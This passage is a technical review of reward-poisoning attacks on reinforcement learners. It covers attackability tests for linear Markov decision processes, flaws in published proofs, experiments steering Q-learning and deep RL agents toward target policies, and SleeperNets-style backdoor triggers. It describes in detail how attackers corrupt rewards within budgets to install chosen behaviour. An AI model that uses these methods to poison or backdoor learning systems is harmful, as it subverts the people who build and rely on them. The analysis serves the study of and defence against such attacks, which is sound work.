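In a linear Markov decision process, each action in each state has d features. The reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θ_h. Each feature also has its own probability distribution over next states, and the feature values are the weights for mixing these distributions. For example, an action with features (0.7, 0.3) earns 70% of the first feature's reward plus 30% of the second's, and mixes their next-state distributions in the same proportions. Expected future reward is mixed in the same way, so Q-values are also linear in the features. A tabular Markov decision process is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

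m* is the largest m for which the attacker can find false weights θ′_h that satisfy three constraints at every step h:

1. In every state that the target policy visits at step h with positive probability, the target action's Q-value under the false rewards is at least m higher than that of any other action.
2. In those states, the false weights give the target action its honest reward.
3. The length of θ′_h is at most √d.

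The second constraint protects target actions on the target policy's path, and the third limits how extreme the false rewards can be. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues compute the Q-values as if the learner followed the target policy after its first action. With that policy and the transitions fixed, the Q-values are linear in the false weights, so standard convex optimization software can find m*.

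An attacker may accept several actions in some states. If all the resulting policies visit the same states, solving the program once is enough to choose among them. Otherwise the attacker has to solve the program separately for each policy, because an acceptable action might lead the learner to a state where the attack no longer works. With two acceptable actions in each of 20 states, that could mean solving it about a million times.

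### What a positive value proves

If m* is positive, the attacker replaces the reward with one computed from the false weights whenever the learner departs from the target policy, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. The margin should then keep total contamination sublinear against any no-regret learner, as in the upper bounds on total cost.

The argument has a gap at states that the target policy never visits. The first constraint doesn't cover these states, and the program assumes that a learner who reaches one follows the target policy there, when a real learner takes whatever action is best.

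Suppose episodes last four steps, and half of them start in state A and half in B. The target policy is to stay put, which earns 0.25 per step in A and 0.6 in B. The learner can get from A to B only through a third state, C. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker reports 0 for every move and for everything the learner does in C. Leaving A and then staying in C earns 0, while staying in A for the whole episode earns 1. The program compares only these two, so m* is positive. But a learner that goes on from C to B earns 0.6 twice, for a total of 1.2, and the attacker can't lower that without changing the reward for staying in B.

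The printed limit of √d allows negative rewards, which are enough to deter the learner in this four-step example. With one feature per state and action, negative rewards are no longer enough to deter the learner in 20-step episodes, although m* is still positive. Replacing the target policy's value in unvisited states with the value of the best continuation would fix the test and keep the program convex.

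### What a negative value proves

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues have to find one no-regret learner that no sublinear attack can keep on the target policy. They choose LSVI-UCB, short for "least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds". At each step of the episode, this learner fits a set of weights to the rewards and estimated future values it has observed, and adds a bonus for actions whose features it has seldom seen. The proof supposes that a sublinear attack does succeed, and derives a contradiction:

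1. The learner follows the target policy in nearly all episodes, so it takes each target action on that policy's path a number of times proportional to T.
2. Total contamination grows more slowly than T, so its effect on these averages disappears. The learner's estimates for target actions approach their honest Q-values.
3. Whenever the learner chooses the target policy late in the run, the target actions have the highest estimates, including bonuses. Their own bonuses have shrunk almost to zero and no other bonus is negative, so the target actions are at least level without bonuses, apart from a vanishing error.
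4. The learner's weights for Q-values correspond to weights for rewards. These satisfy the first two constraints with a margin of at least 0 in the limit, so m* can't be negative.

This explains why protecting the rewards of target actions restricts the attacker so little. An attacker with a sublinear budget can change those rewards, but the average change must approach zero over time. This is why the weight returns to 1 in the discount example.

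The proof has a problem with the limit on length. To show that the reconstructed reward weights satisfy this limit, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues keep the learner's weights so small that no estimated Q-value, before bonuses, can exceed 1/(2S), where S is the number of states (0.025 for 20 states). But the second step of the proof requires the estimates to approach honest Q-values, which can be as large as H. The estimates can meet both conditions only if the target policy earns almost no reward.

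They also keep the learner's weights small by making its regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, grow with the square root of the number of episodes. Standard LSVI-UCB keeps the regularisation at 1. With 20 states, ten features and ten steps, the regularisation term outweighs the data for about the first 6.4 million episodes. The altered learner's regret is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T, so it is still a no-regret learner, but it isn't the "vanilla" LSVI-UCB that their summary describes.

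The limit doesn't matter when the features alone make m* negative, as in the discount example, because the four steps above don't use it. When m* is negative only because of the limit, an attacker who ignores the limit may succeed. This happens in the two-state environment of Rangi and colleagues if episodes last ten steps and start in either state. With one feature per state and action, the limit keeps every false reward above −1.9, and m* is about −1.0. But a reported reward of −3.5 for switching from state 1 would install the target policy at sublinear cost. For the theorem to hold, the definition of an attackable environment would have to limit the size of false rewards, which it doesn't do now.

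A negative m* guarantees only that at least one no-regret learner can resist the attack. A recommender that ignores discounts and keeps a separate average for each product is also a no-regret learner if it explores sensibly, but the seller can steer it by deleting the rival's clicks. The shop is protected only if its recommender relies on the discount and click rates really are proportional to the discount.

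### When the value is zero

The contradiction in the proof requires m* < 0. For m* = 0, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues argue that forcing the target policy "within the white-box shaping class" of their program would require a positive margin. That class excludes any change to target actions on the target policy's path, including changes so small that their total is sublinear.

Such small changes can be enough. Suppose a recommender's features describe only the product. The seller wants it to show product A rather than B to regulars, and B rather than C to newcomers. Visitors click on A and B half the time each. The second constraint fixes both rewards at 0.5, so A's reward can't exceed B's and m* is 0. Now the seller deletes a few clicks on B, which lowers its reward by δ for everyone, and all clicks on C. A then leads B by δ among regulars, and B still leads C among newcomers.

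Over T visitors, the attacker deletes at most δT clicks on B. If the recommender's regret is 10√T, it shows the wrong product at most 10√T/δ times for small δ. With δ = T^(−1/4), both bounds grow like T^(3/4), so the environment is attackable by the paper's own definition. A learner with higher sublinear regret requires a larger δ, but the same reasoning applies.

In other environments with m* = 0, no attack can work. For instance, if A and B had identical features, no false reward could separate them. So m* = 0 doesn't determine whether an attack can work. Balasubramanian and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem because the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties.

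### Two earlier results as special cases

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that their theorem covers the two-state counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, with m* = −0.1. This value is correct if false rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and episodes can start in either state. The program as printed instead limits the length of the weights to √d = 2, which lets the attacker report negative rewards and makes m* about 1.65. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 but every episode starts in state 1, the attacker may change the reward for staying in state 2, and m* is 0.25. The theorem reproduces the counterexample only if the range restriction replaces its third constraint. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues allow this substitution but introduce it for a different case.

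That case is the per-step bound Δ of Zhang and colleagues. With Δ in place of the limit on length, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues claim that

m* = 2/(1 + γ) × (Δ − Δ3)

which would make Δ3, the threshold above which an attack on Q-learning always works, the exact boundary. Their proof doesn't lead to this formula. It starts from the long-run limit on how far an attacker can shift any entry of the learner's table, and arrives at

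m ≤ 2Δ/(1 − γ) − 2Δ3/(1 + γ)

The next line is the claimed formula, with the first denominator changed from 1 − γ to 1 + γ. Without that change, the bound is zero at Δ = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) × Δ3. This is Δ2, the threshold below which every attack fails, so the derivation gives the lower threshold instead of the upper one.

The claimed formula does have a meaning. It is the lead that the target action gets in the attack that Zhang and colleagues use to prove Δ3. That attack raises the rewards of target actions, which the second constraint forbids, and it isn't the best one available. The one-state environment, with rewards of 1 for *good* and 0.5 for *bad*, γ = 0.9 and Δ3 = 0.475, shows how far the formula is from the largest lead an attacker can give *bad*:

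| Δ | Claimed formula | Largest lead if both rewards can change | Largest lead if *bad* is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The formula is negative at Δ = 0.3, even though an attacker who can change both rewards succeeds there, and positive at Δ = 0.49, even though an attacker who obeys the second constraint fails. The comparison also mixes two standards of success, finite off-target time and sublinear total contamination. The theorem therefore gives no new information about whether Δ3 could be lower.

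### Attackers who have to learn the environment

The attacker has to know the honest rewards and the transitions to compute m*. Wang and colleagues show how it can attack a linear bandit without knowing them in advance. For the first T1 steps, the attacker reports rewards computed from invented weights that make the target action look best. The learner then mostly takes that action, and the attacker records the honest rewards for it. The attacker uses these rewards to estimate the target's average reward and runs the test. If the result is positive, it lowers only the other actions' rewards from then on.

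A longer first stage improves the estimate but leaves the learner with more misleading data to overcome. Against LinUCB, and leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, the cost is of order

T1 + √(T × T1) + T/√T1

Over a million steps, this total is about 110,000 for T1 = 100, 64,000 for T1 = 1,000 and 120,000 for T1 = 10,000. The best T1 is of order √T, which gives a total of order T^(3/4). Against Robust Phase Elimination, a learner designed to tolerate contamination, the best total in the analysis is of order T^(4/5).

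At the start of the second stage, the attack on LinUCB uses a single false reward to correct all the earlier misleading rewards for the target action. If the learner chose the target action 1,000 times in the first stage and the attack overstated each reward by 0.3, the correction is about −300, which a filter for outlying rewards would catch. Wang and colleagues leave open whether one method could steer every no-regret learner without knowing the weights.

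Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a combinatorial bandit environment that an attacker can exploit only if it knows the environment beforehand. An attacker that has to learn the environment can't find the attack in time, so a positive test result is of no use to it.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the two-stage method to linear Markov decision processes. Their attacker knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. It first looks for weights under which every target action scores higher than its alternatives, and estimates just enough about the transitions to turn these into false rewards. In the second stage it estimates the target policy's Q-values from the honest rewards it has recorded, and penalises every other action by more than its largest plausible advantage. With T1 = √T, they bound total contamination by order

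d^(3/2) × H^(5/2) × S × T^(3/4)

up to logarithmic factors. For ten features, ten steps and 20 states, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is 200,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who rewrote every one of them would spend at most 10T, and the bound is below that only after about 10^17 episodes. Rangi and colleagues have a bound of order √T for an attacker who starts with as little knowledge, but theirs can report a very low reward for any action without regard to features.

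The theorem also assumes much of what an attacker would want to know. The learner must be an optimistic one that builds a model of the transitions. The first stage must succeed quickly, the second must find a margin of order 1/S, and the attacker must be able to spread its corrections over later rewards while keeping them between 0 and 1. The learner's regret after the switch between stages must also stay below a certain bound. The T^(3/4) rate depends on this bound, which is assumed rather than derived.

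The margin in the second stage is the least safe of these to assume. The penalty must leave all target actions unchanged, so it can act only along feature directions orthogonal to every target action. A learner following the target policy generates no data about honest rewards in those directions. The attacker therefore has to assume the worst case for those rewards, and may need a penalty whose weights exceed the allowed limit.

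If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that this means only that their construction didn't work with the available data and the states considered. A different attack might still succeed. Suppose two actions have identical features in a state that the target policy never visits but the learner could reach. The first stage fails because it requires the target action to score strictly higher there too, yet an attacker who knew the environment would have no reason to care which action the learner preferred in that state.

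## Experiments on small environments and neural-network learners

For a wide range of perturbation sizes, the proofs don't settle whether an attack on a learner with a Q-table can succeed. For neural-network learners, the theorems assume that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. On a five-state chain, attacks seemed to succeed with smaller perturbations than the proofs require. Attacks on neural networks moved the learner's actions much closer to the target policy, but the penalties were usually several times as large as the rewards the learner normally earned.

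### The chain with known thresholds

Zhang and colleagues calculated the thresholds for their five-state chain, where the attacker wants the learner to keep walking into the wall at the left end. No attack can keep the learner on this policy if Δ is below Δ2 = 0.0069. Their non-adaptive attack always succeeds if Δ is above Δ3 = 0.132, and the Fast Adaptive Attack needs about Δ4 = 1. They ran each attack 1,000 times, for 100,000 steps per run, against a Q-learner with an exploration rate of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.9 and a Q-table initialized to 0.

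| Attack | Δ | Mean off-target time |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive attack from the proof of Δ3 | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack with learned corrections | 1 | 13 |

The 9,430 steps are close to the 8,040 that an exploring learner needs on average to reach the wall, so most of the non-adaptive attack's steps pass before the learner gets there. The best non-adaptive attack that Zhang and colleagues found improved only slightly with larger perturbations, as Δ rose from 0.1 to 1.

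The 13-step attack was itself found by reinforcement learning. TD3, a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions, takes the learner's latest step and whole Q-table as input and outputs a number to add to the perturbation from the Fast Adaptive Attack. It is penalized for every target state where the target action's Q-value doesn't yet lead by a set margin. Training took five million simulated steps (5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps) and shortened the attack by about 17 steps. An attacker could train this way only with an accurate simulator of both the environment and the learner.

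The constant learning rate of 0.9 violates the theorems' step-size condition, so these runs don't test the L^5 bound on off-target time. With a covering time L of about 8,000 steps, L^5 would be about 3 × 10^19, too large for any simulation to check.

Zhang and colleagues also tried Δ = 0.1, which is below both Δ3 and Δ4. At this size adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones, but every attack still kept off-target time far below 100,000 steps. They conclude that all the attacks are feasible at 0.1 and that the thresholds aren't tight.

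A direct calculation supports their conclusion about the thresholds but not the one about feasibility. With Δ = 0.1, the attacker can raise the reward for walking into the wall from −0.1 to 0, so staying there forever is worth 0. It can also lower each of the four rewards on the way to the goal by 0.1, to −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 0.9, going to the goal is then worth 0.04, which is still better than staying. Staying becomes better only when Δ exceeds about 0.103. This limit also applies to adaptive attackers, for the same reason as in the one-state environment. The calculation assumes that the last move originally earns 0.9, which is the goal's reward of 1 minus the 0.1 penalty for moving. This assumption reproduces the published values of Δ2 and Δ3.

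The success at Δ = 0.1 must therefore have been temporary, unless the simulation differed from this description, for example by limiting the length of episodes. A run of 100,000 steps is too short to show whether the success lasts, because a learner that prefers to go right returns to the wall only about 13 times in such a run, and its Q-values there don't change between visits.

### Longer chains and a grid

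Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states, with Δ = 2 so that the per-step bound wouldn't limit any attack. Off-target time grew exponentially with the number of states for the best non-adaptive attack they found, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks. Linear growth is much slower than the exponential bound that Theorem 5 gives for these chains.

The measured exponential growth is harder to interpret for the longest chains. On a chain of 12 states including the goal, a learner with an exploration rate of 0.1 would take about 7 trillion steps to reach the wall through random steps alone. If these runs also lasted 100,000 steps, they were too short to measure that time. The result for 12 states would then be either a cut-off value or evidence of a non-adaptive attack that is much faster than waiting for random steps.

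Zhang and colleagues also used a 10-by-10 grid, where the order in which the attacker teaches the target states matters more. They tested two target policies. In both, the target actions form a path, so a learner that enters at the beginning follows it from one target state to the next. In one policy, the path begins at the farthest target state, which the Fast Adaptive Attack teaches first, and TD3 could hardly improve the attack. In the other, the farthest target state is in the middle of the path, and the Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 steps, compared with about 500 for the version with learned corrections.

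In a small test, Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. The DQN had already learned CartPole, a standard task in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. The attacker had no target policy and aimed to make the learner perform as badly as possible. Subtracting 1.1 from every reward makes each step worth −0.1, so the learner does best by letting the pole fall as soon as possible. An attack trained with TD3 degraded the learner's performance much faster than this constant change. To keep the attacker's task manageable, the researchers froze every layer of the network except the last, so the test provides little evidence about a network that is still learning all its weights.

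### Making deep learners perform badly

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested attackers who know neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. They used eight simulated control tasks and six deep reinforcement learning algorithms that were standard at the time, including variants of DQN. They designed the attacks to make the learner perform poorly, and they state that the attacks can't make it adopt a target policy.

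They compared three attacks:

- The random-time attack changes rewards by a fixed amount at random steps.
- The action-evasion attack penalises actions close to those of an arbitrary policy, so that the learner avoids them.
- The action-inducing attack penalises actions far from those of a randomly generated policy, so that the learner imitates it.

All three had limits on the size of each change, the number of altered steps, and the total change per episode. The largest permitted change was between 3 and 7 times the range of average rewards per step, because smaller changes might not have affected the learner. Xu and colleagues write that they kept the total change per episode below the difference between the best and worst possible episode rewards. But in MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, they allowed a total change of 200 per episode although the difference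 was only 100.

The most detailed published results are for Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The table gives the reward per episode of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs. The attack here targets two learners, SAC and TD3.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random-time | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
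| SAC, action-evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action-inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random-time | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action-evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action-inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

The action-evasion attack ruined both learners by altering the rewards on 2% of the 600,000 steps. Each altered reward changed by 25, so total contamination was at most 300,000. A learner that earned 3.5 per step throughout would collect 2.1 million, about seven times as much. Random changes to the same number of steps had little effect, so the choice of which actions to penalise matters a great deal.

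The action-inducing attack did worse when it attacked 2% of steps than when it attacked 1%, but results varied widely between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Neither of the two targeted methods was better on every task. A few attacks failed, such as those on a DQN variant in LunarLander, and Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumption of an efficient learner may not have held there.

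Xu and colleagues also varied the size of the penalty in tasks with discrete actions, this time without limiting the number of altered steps. Small penalties had little effect, larger ones lowered performance sharply, and beyond some size further increases changed little. One would expect this pattern if a threshold existed. But low performance doesn't show that the learner adopted any particular policy. Even for the action-inducing attack, which in discrete tasks is the same as a targeted attack with a random target, they measured reward rather than agreement with the target.

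### Steering deep learners to a chosen policy

Xu and Singh measured how closely the learner's actions matched the target actions by the average distance between them. Their attack lowers each reward by Δ times this distance for the action taken. For discrete actions the distance is 0 or 1, so the average is the share of actions that differ from the target. For continuous actions the distance is a fraction of the largest possible distance. For example, the average is 0.3 if a robot's command to every joint is off by 30% of its range.

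The target policies were random policies, as well as "medium" and "expert" policies saved from learners trained without an attack. The table gives some of the results for two discrete and two continuous tasks. Acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing upwards, and Walker2d is a two-legged robot.

| Task and target | Δ | Average distance without attack | Average distance under attack | Average change per step |
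|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, random | 5 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole, expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, random | 30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The attack reduced the distance to the target policy in every case, but not always enough to say that the learner had adopted it. With the expert target in CartPole, the learner still took an off-target action in nearly a quarter of its steps. These figures are averaged over all of training, including the early steps, so the final policy may have been closer to the target.

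The attacks were also easier to notice than the paper's phrase "limited budgets" suggests. In CartPole, the attacker changed rewards by an average of 1.2 per step, more than the unaltered reward of 1. In Walker2d, the average was 9, about twice what an expert policy earns per step. Because the unaltered reward in CartPole is always 1, a designer could block the attack by rejecting any other value. The same defence would work in MountainCar, where the reward is −1 at every step.

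Random targets were easier to install than expert ones in all four tasks, although they are usually much worse policies and, in the theory, worse targets require larger perturbations. Both findings can hold if Δ was large enough for all the targets, so that the remaining distance depended on how hard the target was to learn. For example, a robot that follows a random policy may fall early and see few different states, while imitating an expert requires the right action in many more.

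Xu and Singh found that very small penalties left the learner about as far from the target policy as no attack did, probably because that policy was no longer the best one under the poisoned rewards. Above that size, larger penalties reduced the number of off-target actions but added more contamination for each one, so total contamination could rise or fall. The 2020 bounds by Rakhsha and colleagues contain the same trade-off. Their simulations also showed that changing transitions as well as rewards can lower the attack cost.

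### When the attacker runs out of budget

In a second set of experiments, Xu and Singh limited total contamination and stopped the attack once it reached the limit. In MountainCar, the largest penalty was 3 and the highest limit was an average of 0.3 per step, or 72,000 over a run of 240,000 steps. At that limit, the attacker could apply the largest penalty to 24,000 off-target actions, a tenth of all steps.

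They compared this with a "greedy" attack that also adds 3 to the reward of every target action. Because the greedy attack changes every reward, it used up the same budget in the first 24,000 steps, and the learner received only unaltered rewards for the other 90% of the run. The learner's distance from the target then soon began to rise, in some cases above that of an unattacked learner.

The attack that penalises only off-target actions stayed effective much longer. The distance fell quickly, stayed low for most of the run, and rose only slowly towards the end, when it was still below the level without an attack. Xu and Singh explain that by the time the budget runs out, the learner seldom tries the actions whose unpoisoned rewards would correct its mistake.

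This supports leaving the rewards for target actions unchanged, as the theory suggests for learners with low regret. But it doesn't show that the learner had permanently adopted the target policy. An average over the run can make the attack look successful because the learner followed the target policy for a long time, even if it was already returning to its original policy at the end. With twice as many steps and the same budget, the attack might look much less successful.

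For continuous actions, they also tested a fixed penalty for any action outside a set radius around the target action. It required more contamination and left the learner farther from the target than the proportional penalty did. A proportional penalty shrinks with every small move towards the target action, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same until the learner happens to enter the radius.

### A test of the attackability prediction

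In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their theory on HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, using the 2025 version of Xu and Singh's attack as a baseline. In HalfCheetah, which comes from the MuJoCo physics simulator, a two-legged robot has to run forward. The three tasks aren't linear in known features, so the team trained a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear, then solved their convex program for those features. They classed an environment as vulnerable if the largest margin m* was positive, and as robust otherwise.

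They trained a learner on altered rewards to obtain target policies that run backwards in HalfCheetah, climb the opposite hill in MountainCar, and hold the pendulum at 90 degrees instead of upright. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features in each class and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: total change levelled off | Predicted vulnerable: target reached | Predicted robust: total change did not level off | Predicted robust: target not reached |
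|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions agree well with the outcomes, even allowing for sampling error. If the 100 cases are independent, the 88% for MountainCar has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 93%. Some of the exceptions are consistent with the theory. In MountainCar, the learner reached the target in 12 of the 100 cases predicted to be robust, but total change levelled off in only 8. In at least 4 cases, then, the attacker succeeded while total change kept growing, which the theory allows in a robust environment.

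The prediction applies to a set of learned features, not to the task itself. Retraining the feature network on HalfCheetah produces different features, which can move the same task from one class to the other. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction may not hold for the original, nonlinear environment, although their conclusion refers to attack success "in the original environments". A developer can use this test to judge whether a learner that uses a particular set of features is likely to resist, but not whether HalfCheetah is safe.

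The test is also not fully independent of the prediction, because the white-box attack takes its false rewards from the same program that makes the prediction. If that program finds no rewards that put the target policy ahead, an attack built on its solution will probably fail, even if another attack would work. The baseline attack doesn't use the program, so its failures in environments predicted to be robust would be stronger evidence, but the published percentages aren't broken down by attack.

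Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues compared the weights of the two policy networks to decide whether the learner had reached the target. But networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weight matrices but not the output. Some attacks could therefore have been counted as failures even though the learner behaved like the target policy, which would make robust environments look more robust than they are. Comparing the actions that both policies choose in the same states, as Xu and Singh did, would avoid this problem.

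The measure of total change has a different weakness. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues expect it to grow faster than linearly in robust environments. But if no single change exceeds B and an episode has H steps, each episode adds at most B × H, so the total cannot keep growing faster than linearly. The theorem itself rules out only sublinear growth.

Even linear growth is hard to recognise in 20,000 episodes. Between episodes 10,000 and 20,000, a total cost proportional to T grows by 100%, one proportional to T^(3/4) by 68%, and one proportional to √T by 41%. These rates are easy to tell apart if the total has only one component. But in the two-state environment of Rangi and colleagues, an attack whose costs are mostly of order √T can have a small linear component that dominates only after billions of episodes. That attack would appear sublinear in a test of 20,000 episodes.

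### Fixed and range-limited changes in backdoor attacks

Backdoor attacks train the learner to take a target action when a trigger appears. Earlier attacks gave a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for others. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) argue in *SleeperNets* that no fixed amount works in every environment, because later rewards can outweigh it. Their attack instead adjusts the false reward to account for what the learner would gain or lose afterwards.

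The required bonus and penalty can vary greatly with the discount factor γ, as in the example where the target action forgoes a reward of 1 at every later step and neither action has a reward of its own. At γ = 0.9 the later rewards are worth 9, so a bonus and a penalty of 5 each are enough, because the target action is then worth 5 and the other action −5 + 9 = 4. At γ = 0.99 the later rewards are worth 99, so the bonus and penalty would each have to exceed 49.5.

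Adjusted rewards can fall far outside the range of unpoisoned rewards. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues later found that attacks relying on such rewards fail when the designer enforces that range. They made the attack work again by also changing the learner's records of which actions it had taken, so the attack was no longer reward poisoning alone. This agrees with Rangi and colleagues' results on combined attacks.

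### What a failed attack leaves open

Zhang and colleagues trained TD3 to attack the learner without starting from the Fast Adaptive Attack, on chains of 6 and 12 states and on the grid with each of its two target policies. TD3 failed to make the learner adopt all the target actions in any of these four experiments, while the Fast Adaptive Attack installed the complete target policy in all of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TD3, which explores by adding random noise to its perturbations, seldom led the learner to the rarer target states and so did not learn how to attack there.

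Someone who had tried only TD3 might have concluded that these target policies were safe, and repeating the experiment wouldn't have corrected the mistake. If an attack fails in 1,000 independent runs, its chance of success is probably below 0.3%, but those runs provide no evidence about untried attacks. A successful run is more informative because it shows that perturbations of that size can be enough in that environment, at least for the length of the run.

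In small environments, calculation can settle whether an attack is feasible when simulation can't, as it does for Δ = 0.1 on the five-state chain. The calculation requires listing the values of all states and actions, which is impossible for a robot with continuous movements. For such a learner, experiments can give only the smallest perturbation with which a known attack has succeeded, and a better attack may succeed with a smaller one.
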